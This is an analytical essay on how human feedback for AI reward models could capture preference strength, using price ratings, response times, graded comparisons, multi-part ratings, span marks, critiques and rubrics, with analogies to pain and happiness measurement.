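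In the simulated experiment, an existing reward model took the place of the raters. One language model learned from the exact gaps between the reward model's scores, and another learned only which response scored higher. The first earned 50% more reward on average, and it was doing better after 2,000 training steps than the second was after more than 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that cardinal feedback would be better even if a developer could collect only a tenth as much of it. The step counts support a seventh rather than a tenth, and only if the ratings contain no errors. The reward model, which they had tuned on the real price ratings, produced both the training data and the final scores. The experiment therefore shows how useful perfect knowledge of preference strength could be, but real raters can't provide that knowledge.

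The last experiment trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on the real price ratings. In all but the final row of this table, the figures are the share of test pairs on which the trained model favoured the same response as the rater:

| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
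| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on prices did worse on style and slightly better on substance. Whitfill and Slocum interpret this as a sign that the method prioritizes important improvements, and the pattern is consistent with that. But both models did barely better than chance over all pairs, and worse than chance on pairs that differ in substance. The style result may also rest on very few pairs. The paper doesn't give the number, but the accuracies of 66.7% and 55.6% match 6 and 5 correct answers out of 9.

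The win rate on Arena-Hard rose by more than half, but with 500 prompts that is a rise from roughly 19 wins to 30, which could be due to chance. The two models scored nearly the same on tests with right answers, such as MMLU.

The results also depended heavily on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. When Whitfill and Slocum cut this penalty to a tenth of its original size, the price-trained model's score on all pairs rose to 65.0%, while the choice-trained model scored 50.0%. When they instead raised it to 2.5 times its original size, both models scored 34.0%. This makes it hard to say how much of any difference between them came from the prices.

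### Whether the prices measure strength

As a check on quality, Whitfill and Slocum tested how well each kind of training predicted prices that the model hadn't seen. Training on prices cut the squared error by 56% compared with training on choices. They argue that the errors would have been similar if the prices had been pure noise, but a test scored against prices favours a model trained to predict them even then. Suppose the prices were pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. A model that learned to always predict the average price would have a mean squared error of 1. A model whose predictions had the same average and spread as the prices but were unrelated to them would have an error of 2. The first model's error would be 50% lower, although its predictions contained no information about the strength of a preference.

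The Bradley-Terry model makes no assumption about how many large and small gaps between responses a dataset contains. It uses a logistic curve for the noise in a choice between two particular responses. So a second argument, that the prices contradict the model because their distribution has a sharper peak and thinner tails than this curve, doesn't work.

The payments were also hypothetical, and people may exaggerate when they don't have to pay. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found no major difference between real and hypothetical payments. They also divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation, which cancels any exaggeration by the same factor on every item. But, as with z-scores, this correction works only if all the raters see a similar mix of serious and trivial differences.

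On a small set of shared items, the raters agreed about 67% of the time. If this figure measures agreement on which response was better, chance alone would produce 50%. Raters also earned bonuses for agreement, which gave them a reason to name the amount they expected others to name.

Vlaev and colleagues (2009) found that the price people pay to avoid a pain depends on which other pains they are offered. If AI raters behave the same way, a rater might offer $5 to correct a wrong date when the other errors in the batch are spelling mistakes, but only $1 when they are medical errors. Prices would then be subject to the context effects found with rating scales, even though money comes in equal steps.

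Whitfill and Slocum suggest that future studies could give raters a fixed budget, which would probably make this worse. With $100 to divide among a batch, a rater has to pay less for the date if the batch also contains several medical errors. They tried a better option for part of the dataset, where raters gave a reference improvement a value of 1 and valued everything else relative to it. If every batch included the same reference, the developer could put values from different batches on a common scale.

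### Response times in happiness surveys

Raters may also reveal how strongly they feel by how long they take to answer. In experiments going back to 1931, people picked the brighter of two lights faster when the difference in brightness was larger. People also choose faster between foods, lotteries and sums of money when they clearly prefer one option.

Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, use this effect to answer Bond and Lang's argument that relabelling a happiness scale can reverse almost any finding. Suppose a survey offers only two answers, "happy" and "unhappy". Someone who is delighted will answer "happy" at once, while someone who is barely content will hesitate. Response times therefore provide information about differences between people who gave the same answer. We can conclude that group A is happier than group B, without assuming anything about the size of the steps, if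 both of these conditions hold for every time t:

```
share of A answering "happy" within t seconds    ≥  the same share of B
share of A answering "unhappy" within t seconds  ≤  the same share of B
```

Without response times, the researcher could draw this conclusion only if everyone in A answered "happy" and everyone in B answered "unhappy". The new conditions are much easier to meet, but they can still fail. Suppose 70% of A and 60% of B answer "happy", but only 10% of A do so within a second, compared with 20% of B. B may then contain more people who are extremely happy, so the researcher can't be sure that A is the happier group.

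Liu and Netzer tested the idea in an online survey of about 8,000 people. After answering "rather happy", for example, a participant chose between "very happy" and "moderately happy". On average, people who chose the more extreme follow-up answer had answered the original question faster. This was true in all 28 comparisons across seven questions, and 25 of the differences were significant at the 1% level. Because some people answer every question quickly, the researchers adjusted each person's times by how long they took to state their marital status.

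With two possible answers, the method could rank every pair of groups on risk-taking and on satisfaction with work and social life, but only some pairs on overall happiness. With three possible answers it couldn't rank any pairs, because response times for the middle answer are hard to interpret. Someone who feels slightly better than neutral is further from answering "unhappy" but closer to answering "happy", so they could answer faster or slower. Response times would therefore add little to a 0 to 10 rating, which has nine answers between its two ends, and are better suited to a choice between two responses.

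The effect is also very small for individuals. In Liu and Netzer's regressions, whether someone gave the more extreme follow-up answer accounted for only about 0.5% of the variation in response times. A researcher can average out the other variation across thousands of people, but a single quick answer is almost no evidence that someone is very happy.

### Learning preferences from choices and times

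To learn from response times, most AI researchers use the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person gathers evidence about two options bit by bit, with random errors, and chooses as soon as the evidence for one of them reaches a threshold. A stronger preference makes the evidence build up faster. If r is the strength of the preference for A and the threshold is 1, then:

```
share choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(-2r))
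average time     = (share choosing A - share choosing B) / r
```

The first line is the Bradley-Terry formula with a gap of 2r. The second adds new information, as these examples show:

| Strength r | Share choosing A | Average time (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |
| 8 | almost 100% | 0.13 |

A developer with a hundred raters could not tell a strength of 4 from a strength of 8 by their choices alone, because nearly all of them would choose A in both cases. But the raters would take half as long to choose, on average, at a strength of 8. If the model is right, the developer can recover r by dividing the difference between the shares choosing A and B by the average time.

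*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) applies this calculation to a program that learns what someone likes by asking a series of either-or questions. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to people in three existing datasets of choices and response times, then used the fitted models to simulate answers. Given the same total answering time, the program found the person's favourite option more often when it used response times as well as choices. Response times helped most when preferences were strong, and added little for close calls without making the results worse.

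Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, adapted the idea to neural networks used as reward models. Many datasets have only one choice and one response time for each pair of options, so the average time has to be estimated, and mistakes in that estimate distort the scores. They designed a training penalty that is much less sensitive to these mistakes. For simple reward models, they proved that the error from choices alone grows exponentially as preferences get stronger, while the error with response times grows far more slowly. The method also had lower errors than training on choices alone in a test on a dataset of about 500,000 AI-generated images. But both the choices and the times in that test were simulated with the drift-diffusion model, which the method assumes is correct.

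Kaufmann and colleagues make weaker assumptions. They use response times only to rank comparisons from strongest to weakest, and they rank each rater's comparisons separately so that a fast rater doesn't seem to have stronger preferences than a slow one. If a rater took 1.2 seconds over one pair and 2.3 seconds over another, the reward model should give the first pair a larger gap, but the times don't determine how much larger. In simulations, the method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training using 61% to 83% of the data. The advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the times, so it came from the information in them.

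For their test on language models, Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement between raters instead of response times. Agreement has the same weakness as the Bradley-Terry gap, since raters agree about obvious spelling mistakes too.

Response times could also help when raters disagree. In the pooling example, the drift-diffusion model predicts that the 40% who strongly prefer B would decide in less than half the time of the 60% who slightly prefer A. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a developer can use such differences to recover the average preference, even if the raters are anonymous and each makes only one choice. They tested the method on simulated data and on a real dataset in which people chose between money now and more money later. It came close to the best achievable result, while the error from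 using choices alone stopped falling even as they added more data. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) similarly argues that a reward model can adapt to every new kind of rater from choices and response times together, but not from choices alone.

These methods need raters to have the same threshold, or at least a known one. Suppose two raters have equally strong preferences, but one needs twice as much evidence before choosing. The drift-diffusion model predicts that the cautious rater will take longer, and dividing choices by times will make that rater's preferences look half as strong. Response time depends on personal habits, just as the number a rater picks on a scale does. Ranking each rater's comparisons separately removes much of this problem, but it also discards information about whether one rater cares more than another.

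Reading time is a harder problem for AI feedback. People can compare two snacks at a glance, but two long answers may take minutes to read, depending on their length and difficulty. Correcting for length would not solve this, because an obvious spelling mistake takes a second to spot, while a wrong drug dose may take several minutes to check. A method that treats quick choices as strong preferences would then infer a stronger preference for fixing the spelling than for fixing the dose. Response times could therefore be more misleading than choices alone in the case that most needs cardinal feedback.

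None of these studies trained a chatbot's reward model on real raters' response times. Echenique and colleagues note that the standard datasets for training language models don't include them. Collecting them would cost almost nothing, and *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that many experiments already store time stamps that researchers can use to calculate response times. A developer with such records could check whether raters are faster when they label a response "much better" than when they label it "slightly better".

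### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Developers could also infer the strength of a preference from ordinary ratings by subtracting one response's rating from the other's. This makes sense only if ratings and comparisons of the same responses broadly agree. In a 2023 study, Bansal and colleagues reported that the two disagreed about 60% of the time, for both people and AI graders. A rater can give two responses the same rating and still slightly prefer one, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a contradiction.

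Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found much closer agreement in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Their raters scored each of two responses on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities. They then compared the two on a six-step scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better, with no option for a tie. Three to five raters judged most pairs, and the researchers averaged the three most similar comparisons. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated with the graded comparisons at 0.90.

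This figure may overstate how interchangeable the two formats are. The raters compared the responses just after rating them, so they could have based the comparison on their ratings. Keeping only the most similar comparisons also removed some of the noise. A fairer test would use different raters for each format or separate the two tasks by several days.

Even so, the comparisons contained information that the ratings lacked. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, raters consistently preferred one response 45.5% of the time. A five-point scale forces a rater to give the same number to responses that differ only slightly, whereas a comparison draws attention to the difference. Conversely, 7.4% of the samples showed no overall preference even though the ratings differed by at least a point. Wang and colleagues think this is mostly because raters' opposing preferences cancelled out.

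They then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model on each kind of data. These are the scores on RewardBench:

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with strength as a weight | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with strength as a weight | 93.7 |

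Ratings beat comparisons that recorded only the winner, but most of the difference disappeared when stronger preferences counted for more in training. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters less than using all the information in it. The margin method used the same strength labels but didn't help, so how a developer uses the labels can matter more than having them. This is a reason to learn the spacing between the labels from the data, as Afsharrad and colleagues do.

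Training on ratings first and comparisons second gave the highest score, which suggests that each format provides information the other lacks. A final adjustment to the model's weights raised that score to 94.1. These differences are small. RewardBench also checks only which response scores higher, so it can't show whether a reward model has learned how much better one response is.

A reward model trained on ratings mostly gives scores between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can use them to discard every response below a fixed standard. The best model trained on comparisons gave scores from -33.5 to 2.7, which a developer can't use this way.

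Knowing the strength of preferences made almost no difference when Wang and colleagues trained a language model directly on the comparisons, using DPO. The model scored 52.8 on Arena-Hard when they used only which response won, 52.6 when they also used strength as a margin, and 52.9 when they used it as a weight, each give or take about 3 points. Whitfill and Slocum reported a gain on the same test from similar training, but their model was much smaller and rarely won.

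Researchers could test whether prices capture something that labels such as "much better" miss by collecting both for the same pairs and recording how long each rater took. They could then ask a separate group to choose between whole models, and check which measure best predicts those choices. Using a separate group would prevent raters from adding up the prices they had already given.

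## Whether multi-part and written feedback does better than one number

Prices and response times may give a developer a better number, but a single number doesn't explain a rater's preference. If a rater would pay $5 to get one answer instead of another, the developer can't tell from the price whether the worse answer was wrong, rude or too long. Raters could explain this by scoring several qualities separately, marking passages, writing critiques, editing the answer or working through a rubric, which is a list of points that a good answer should cover.

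All of these formats collect more data than a single number, so they can improve a model without recovering anything that the number lost. A fair test would compare two formats on the same items with the same total rater time. If choosing between two responses takes two minutes and writing a critique takes another eight, the test should compare 1,000 pairs that each have a choice and a critique from one rater with the same 1,000 pairs that each have choices from five raters. The test should also measure success independently of the format. A model trained on critiques will write critiques that look more human, but that doesn't show that people prefer the responses it helps to produce. If a strong language model interprets the critiques, the training on choices should get similar help.

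### Longer pain questionnaires

Doctors have had alternatives to the single pain score since at least 1975, when the McGill Pain Questionnaire was published. It lists 78 words in 20 groups, and patients pick the word in each group that best describes their pain, if any does. One group runs from "flickering" to "pounding", while others cover fear, exhaustion and overall severity. Each word has a value based on its place in its group, and researchers often add up the values. A patient can reach the same total with many mild words or a few severe ones.

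In the Brief Pain Inventory, patients rate the intensity of their pain and also, from 0 to 10, how much it has interfered with their general activity, mood, walking, work, relations with other people, sleep and enjoyment of life. Researchers usually average these seven answers into an interference score. Both questionnaires take minutes rather than seconds, and having more questions gives patients more to skip. Researchers usually calculate the interference score if a patient has answered at least four of the seven questions, so two patients' scores may cover different parts of life.

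Separate questions could help because patients already mix several things into one number. In interviews that Griffin and colleagues describe, people with chronic pain said their score also reflected distress and how much they could do. Valero Quintero and colleagues cite advice from IMMPACT, a group that makes recommendations for pain trials, to measure intensity, physical function and emotional function separately, along with overall improvement and side effects. Some instruments combine the answers into one score again. The back pain patients in Griffin and colleagues' study got an impact score that covers intensity, interference and function, so someone in severe pain who keeps working can get the same score as someone in milder pain who can't work.

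It is unclear whether longer questionnaires detect the effects of treatment better than a single number, at least after surgery. Baamer and colleagues reviewed 31 studies of pain scales in surgical patients, with 12,498 participants in total. Seven tested responsiveness to treatment, and only two of these included the McGill questionnaire, with 75 and 200 patients. Most of the 31 studies did not meet the reviewers' standards.

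In functional assessment, a nurse or doctor instead judges whether pain stops the patient from coughing, breathing deeply, turning in bed or walking. Baamer and colleagues found only one study of such a tool. It compared a score for pain's effect on breathing with the 0 to 10 scale in 93 people who had abdominal surgery. Agreement with the old scale can't show that a new one adds information, because perfect agreement would make the new score redundant, and poor agreement could come from either new information or noise. A better study would check which score predicts chest infections, time in hospital or the need for more medicine.

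A single pain score is an imperfect guide to treatment. According to Baamer and colleagues, the usual cut-offs for moderate and severe pain don't match patients' desire for more pain relief. They also cite research in which treating patients according to their pain score more than doubled sedation-related side effects. The main argument for functional assessment is therefore that breathing and walking matter for recovery, whether or not it measures pain more accurately.

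A score built from several questions also becomes more reliable just by averaging out random error. In Benjamin and colleagues' wellbeing survey, the shifter (a person's tendency to rate high or low) had a standard deviation of about 8 points out of 100, and random error had one of about 16. If each person has the same shifter on every question, the typical error is:

```
one answer:                √(8² + 16²)      = 18
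average of seven answers:  √(8² + 16² / 7)  = 10
```

The average is much more accurate, but asking the same question on seven occasions could reduce the error as much. Neither method reduces the 8 points that come from the person's habit. Asking different questions can also reveal a difference between two qualities, such as pain and sleep, but to show this a study has to compare them with one question asked repeatedly.

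### Separate ratings for several qualities

Raters can score an AI response's correctness, clarity and tone separately, and a reward model can learn to predict each score. Further training usually needs one reward, though, so the developer has to weight the scores and add them up. Suppose one response gets 4 for correctness and 1 for tone, while another gets 2 and 4. The first scores higher, 3.1 to 2.6, if correctness has a weight of 0.7 and tone 0.3, but the second scores higher, 3 to 2.5, if the weights are equal. Unlike with a single rating, the developer can see these weights and change them without collecting new data.

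Separate ratings still omit a lot. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, point out that a low score for correctness doesn't show where the mistake is, which is a problem when a response runs to thousands of words.

If all the questions concern one underlying quality, researchers can estimate from the data how to combine the answers. *Rating the Raters* (2026) does this for hate speech, using a Rasch model to combine answers about whether a comment insults, humiliates, dehumanizes or calls for violence. To improve the scale, the researchers merged answer options, leaving four for the question about insults and two each for those about dehumanization, violence and genocide. This suggests that the finer distinctions added little. They then placed AI graders on the scale they had built from human answers. Combining answers this way would be harder to justify for helpfulness, because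 an answer can be correct but unpleasant in tone, and no single quantity describes both correctness and tone.

Another possibility is to combine types of feedback. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six types on ten control tasks, such as making a simulated robot walk or a simulated car merge into traffic. The six types were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions that gave the average reward for a group of similar situations and actions, and comparisons between those descriptions. For each type, they trained a reward model on 10,000 pieces of feedback, then used it to train an agent. Other types often matched or beat comparisons, and the two types based on descriptions generally did best.

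However, Metz and colleagues generated all of this feedback from the true reward, which they knew, instead of collecting it from people. They produced ratings by dividing the range of rewards into ten equal steps, so every simulated rater used the scale in the same way. They sometimes added random noise, but not the distortions that pain and wellbeing researchers have found. Descriptions also had an advantage because they supplied an average of the true reward, which a person would struggle to estimate. The experiment gave each type of feedback the same number of items, not the same amount of rater time, and people usually need longer to demonstrate a task than to compare two attempts.

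Combining all six feedback types did not reliably help. Metz and colleagues averaged the six reward models' scores, which again left the agent with one number. The combination did as well as the best single type in one running task, but no better than the average type in a walking task. They also found that a reward model's correlation with the true reward was a poor predictor of how well the agent learned. A simulated humanoid nearly matched an expert even though its reward model had a low correlation with the true reward. Researchers comparing feedback formats should therefore test the model they want to improve as well as the reward model.

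### Marking the passages that need work

The best evidence for richer feedback comes from a small experiment in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025). Four raters read pairs of long answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model. They marked passages they liked and disliked, ticked reasons such as "it's too wordy", and then chose the better answer. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages per response and only 0.5 liked ones.

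To turn the raters' marks into training data, CH-Wang and colleagues gave them to the same Llama model, which fixed one disliked passage at a time from the start of the response to the end. Each fix produced a training pair in which the later version counted as better than the earlier one. The researchers compared training on these pairs with training on the raters' choices between the two original answers.

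Four people then judged responses from the resulting models to 40 new prompts. The researchers converted these judgments to Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a larger gap means a higher expected share of wins:

| Training data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 1383 |
| Choices between two original answers | 1465 |
| Original answer and a version with the first disliked passage fixed | 1525 |
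| Original answer and a version with every disliked passage fixed | 1612 |
| Successive versions, same number of pairs as the other methods | 1620 |
| Successive versions, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 |

The model trained with the best method scored 169 points higher than the model trained on choices, so it should win about 73% of the time when the two are compared. The 95% interval is wide, from 4 to 247 points (about 51% to 81%), because the researchers had only 263 judgments to compare seven models.

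This result nearly passes the test. Both methods used the same items, and marking took only 9% longer than a choice alone (455 seconds per pair versus 419). The extra pairs made little difference, since the method did nearly as well without them. Judges measured the outcome by choosing between whole responses, the same format as the weaker method's training data.

The experiment doesn't show how much the human marks contributed. Llama might have improved its answers without them, and pairs that differ in only a few passages might be easier to learn from than two unrelated answers. CH-Wang and colleagues had not yet tried having a language model supply the marks, a control that would take little effort and would show whether the raters' judgments or the rewriting produced the gain.

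The method also discards some of what raters provide. Llama uses the reasons when it rewrites a passage, but the training pairs record only which version is supposed to be better. Fixing a dangerous error therefore counts the same as removing a repeated phrase. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no estimate of how much each revision improves a response, and that some may not improve it at all. Raters also rarely marked exactly the same passages, perhaps because they noticed different real problems, as the researchers believe, but the disagreement makes careless marks hard to detect.

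### What a written critique adds to a choice

Some reward models write a critique of two responses before choosing between them. Developers usually train these models by rewarding them for choosing the response that people preferred. With only two options, a model can often choose correctly even when its critique is flawed. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this even in strong models. When the models chose correctly, 26% of the critiques from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were flawed, as were 34% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

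The researchers, who work at Alibaba, used human critiques to teach a reward model better reasons. GPT-5-mini extracted the main points from the human critique and the model's critique, then measured how far they overlapped on a scale from 0 to 1. Apart from a penalty for badly formatted answers, the reward was:

```
wrong choice                            0
right choice, overlap of 0.5 or less    1
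right choice, overlap above 0.5         1 + λ
```

λ is a bonus of up to 1 that the developer sets. A critique of several sentences therefore contributes a single yes-or-no answer to the training.

Even so, the bonus raised accuracy on all seven test sets of human preferences and similar judgments. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same data with and without the bonus. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 73.8% on HelpSteer3, for example, and from 54.4% to 57.6% on RewardBench 2. The paper reports an average of 64.8% with the bonus, but its seven figures average 63.4%, compared with 61.6% without it, so the average gain is 1.9 percentage points rather than 3.2.

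Tests in which a program checks the answer give stronger evidence, because the gains can't come from a judge who likes the style of the critiques. The researchers had a language model write eight solutions to each of 164 programming problems and used each reward model to pick one. The reward model trained with critiques picked correct solutions to 86% of the problems, while the one trained only on choices did so for 75%, slightly worse than the language model's usual 77%. On mathematics problems the gap was much smaller, with scores of 67.6% and 66.0%.

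The researchers also trained a language model with each reward model. AI graders preferred the critique-based version's responses 52% of the time and the other version's 39% of the time, with the rest tied. The margin ranged from 5 to 23 percentage points depending on the grader. The critique-based version wrote shorter answers, so the preference wasn't due to longer ones.

The gain may also have come from GPT-5-mini's help, which the model trained only on choices did not have. But in a check on 49 examples, GPT-5-mini correctly judged whether a model's critique was sound 49% of the time on its own and 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that the human critiques contained information GPT-5-mini could not supply.

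The experiment did not hold rater time equal. HelpSteer3's raters wrote 2 to 10 sentences about each response, which must take much longer than choosing the better one. A developer who already has critiques should probably use them, but one deciding what to collect still needs to know whether several more choices per pair would help as much as the critiques.

Only some of the training data had human critiques. When the researchers gave the bonus for those items alone, the reward model did worse than with no bonus at all. They blame inconsistent rewards, since an equally good judgment could get a higher reward on one dataset than on another. To fix this, they trained a second model to predict the bonus for items without critiques.

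### Turning critiques into rubrics

One way to keep more of a critique is to break it into separate points. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, train a model to write a rubric for each pair of responses, listing the points that a good critique of them should make. Another model then labels each point as correctly covered, missing or wrong in the reward model's critique. The score is:

```
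score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)
m = points correctly covered, u = points missing, e = points wrong
```

If a critique covers three of five points, omits one and gets one wrong, its score is 6 / (6 + 1 + 2), or 0.67. Getting a point wrong lowers the score more than leaving it out.

The formula treats all points as equally important, so a critique that misses a dangerous drug dose can get the same score as one that misses an awkward phrase. Raters could weight each point, but then the developer would need to know what the weights mean and whether different raters use them the same way.

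Besides the combined score, Li and colleagues use the individual points in a way that a single score would not allow. When the reward model chooses the wrong response in every attempt, all the attempts get a reward of zero, so it can't learn from the differences between them. The researchers then show the model which points it missed or got wrong and have it try again, without telling it which response people preferred. If it now chooses correctly, they add the new attempt to the training data.

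Models with 4 and 12 billion parameters were trained on 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with only a preferred response. Both did better on seven benchmarks than models trained only on choices. The method also consistently beat the Alibaba researchers' approach of turning each critique into a bonus. The benchmarks mostly measure which response the model prefers, so writing critiques in the expected format doesn't fully explain the improvement.

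The rubrics also relied on a much stronger model, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which turned the human critiques into the example rubrics and supplied the labels used to train the other models to check them. Some of the gain may therefore come from Qwen rather than from the critiques. Having Qwen write rubrics without seeing the critiques would separate the two effects. Here too, it is unclear whether critiques use rater time better than choices do, because the baseline trained on choices did not get extra choices in place of the 12,000 critiques.

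### Feedback and edits in HelpSteer3

The HelpSteer3 project collected written feedback and edits from more than 7,000 people in over 80 countries. Three to five people wrote feedback on each response, and other people then edited some of the responses to follow it. The data include edits of 14,461 responses.

Even the written feedback includes a five-point rating, since each piece begins by calling the response not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. Wang and colleagues used these ratings to keep the three pieces of feedback that agreed best, and dropped the response if those three still disagreed too much. This probably removed some mistakes, but it could also exclude feedback from a rater who had good reasons for an unusual judgment.

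The researchers used the data to train two language models with 70 billion parameters, one to write feedback and one to edit responses. When a user asks a question, a third model drafts an answer, the feedback model writes feedback on it, and the editing model revises it. At first, the editing model often copied the draft unchanged, so the researchers trained a Bradley-Terry reward model to score good edits above bad or missing ones, and then trained the editing model to raise its score. This stage therefore went back to judging each edit by a single number.

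To find out whether the written feedback was useful, they also trained an editing model that never saw any. Neither version in this comparison used the reward model:

| System | AlpacaEval (easier prompts) | MT Bench (medium) | Arena-Hard (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 57.6 | 8.98 | 85.0 |
| Edited without feedback | 67.4 | 9.14 | 84.5 |
| Edited with feedback | 64.4 | 9.12 | 86.4 |

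Wang and colleagues conclude that feedback helps with hard prompts but not easy ones, although the 95% intervals for the two Arena-Hard scores overlap. Their conclusion is plausible because a difficult programming answer may contain a specific mistake that the editor would otherwise overlook. Feedback lowered the AlpacaEval score, and most of the improvement on easier prompts came from learning to edit.

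The system's best result, 92.7 on Arena-Hard, is even weaker evidence for the feedback format. A single draft scored 85.0. Generating 16 answers and choosing the best with an older reward model scored 88.5. With a similar amount of computation and the same reward model, generating eight drafts and many pieces of feedback for each prompt, then selecting an answer, scored 91.0. Switching to a newer reward model brought the score to 92.7. Of the 7.7-point gain, then, about 3.5 points came from choosing among many answers, perhaps 2.5 from feedback and editing, and 1.7 from the newer reward model.

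People also compared the full system's answers with ordinary ones for 50 prompts. Of the 44 usable comparisons, they judged the system's answer better in 16, worse in 7 and about the same in 21. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time. None of these tests compared written feedback or edits with ratings that took raters the same time. HelpSteer3 therefore shows how developers can use such data, but not that collecting it is the best use of raters' time.

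### Using explanations to rescale ratings

Most of these methods use explanations to add detail to a judgment, but an explanation could also help correct the rating itself. If two raters both write that an answer omits one minor fact, but one gives it a 4 and the other a 2, they probably use the scale differently. If the second rater also found a serious error, the lower score may reflect a real difference of judgment. Explanations can therefore supplement calibration questions, which reveal a rater's general habits, by showing what the rater meant by a particular number.

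Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, tested this idea on answers to questions about news articles. Eight online workers judged whether each answer was complete or was missing minor, major or all of the relevant information. They also listed the missing sentences and explained their choice. For one answer, they disagreed about whether the missing information was minor or major, although several mentioned the same omission, that some sherpas might not return to work.

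The researchers then gave GPT-4 the article, the worker's label, the missing sentences and the explanation, and it converted the judgment to a score out of 100. Their rubric, written after they had looked at the explanations, deducted 5 to 30 points for missing minor details and at least 40 for missing a major part of the answer. They kept the label for complete answers at the top of the scale and the label for answers that missed everything at the bottom.

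Three experts used the same rubric to score 145 of the judgments, and the researchers compared GPT-4's scores with the experts' average. These are the average errors in points:

| How the label becomes a score | Missing minor | Missing major | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values of 100, 70, 30 and 0 | 15.1 | 12.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4 without the rubric | 15.6 | 19.8 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4 with the rubric | 7.9 | 14.4 | 8.1 |
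| Fixed values of 100, 79, 51 and 0, from the averages of GPT-4's scores with the rubric | 8.7 | 14.1 | 8.4 |

GPT-4 with the rubric did best overall, and its error of 8.1 points was similar to the average difference between individual experts, 7 to 10 points. But a fixed value for each label did almost as well, as the last row shows. Compared with the first set of fixed values, the second set reduced the error by 1.7 points and GPT-4 reduced it by 2.0. Most of the gain therefore came from spacing the labels better, as ordinal regression does for graded comparisons, rather than from what individual workers wrote.

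The explanations could still help rank answers within a label, which fixed values can't do. Among judgments of "missing minor", GPT-4's ranking correlated at 0.45 with the experts' ranking, close to the 0.51 to 0.62 between pairs of experts. Counting the sentences the worker had listed as missing gave 0.49. For "missing major", the correlations were 0.20 for GPT-4 and 0.35 for the count, neither statistically significant. The count gave poor scores out of 100, but rescaling could fix that. A short factual question about what is missing may therefore recover as much as a written explanation.

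Rescaling also didn't make workers agree more. The average correlation between two workers' judgments was 0.33 before and 0.32 after. Wadhwa and colleagues did not want to remove real disagreement, so they see this as a sign that the method adds detail without doing harm. The full dataset had little room for change, since 85% of its labels were at one end of the scale and GPT-4 didn't change those. The 145 judgments in the main test had a far larger share of middle labels, so the benefit across the whole dataset would be smaller.

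The rubric may also preserve some of the differences in scale use that the method is meant to remove. The smallest deduction for a major omission is 10 points larger than the largest deduction for a minor one, and GPT-4's scores tended to follow the order of the labels. If a strict worker and a lenient worker describe the same omission but choose different labels, GPT-4 will probably still give them different scores. Having GPT-4 score the explanations without seeing the labels would show how much of the disagreement comes from workers drawing the line between minor and major in different places.

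The outcome in this study wasn't independent either. The experts scored the workers' explanations with the same rubric that GPT-4 used, so the results show that GPT-4 can interpret explanations much as experts do, but not that the rescaled scores measure the answers better. To test that, other experts could judge how complete the answers are without seeing any explanations, and researchers could check whether those judgments are closer to the rescaled scores than to the original labels with well-chosen fixed values.

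*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) measured how similar people's and AI graders' reasons for essay scores were, to find out why the scores differ. When the scores differ, similar reasons would suggest that people and AI graders use the scale differently, and different reasons would suggest that they apply different criteria.

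*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) corrects an AI grader without needing explanations from human raters. The grader scores several traits of a text, and a formula fitted to human scores combines them into one number. The method then replaces that number with the human score at the same percentile, so a text that ranks above 80% of the others gets the score that ranks above 80% of the human scores. This makes a strict grader's scores comparable with people's, but it also reproduces the human raters' habits. If they avoided the top of the scale, few corrected scores will fall there.

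Some explanations are also unusable for comparing patients. The back pain patients who explained their scores with examples of other pains gave 1,142 examples. Griffin and colleagues discarded 83 because they had no rating and 262 because they seemed painful only because of the patient's own condition, such as "walking" with a rating of 6. Together these made up almost a third of the examples, although a doctor who knew the patient might still have learned something from them.
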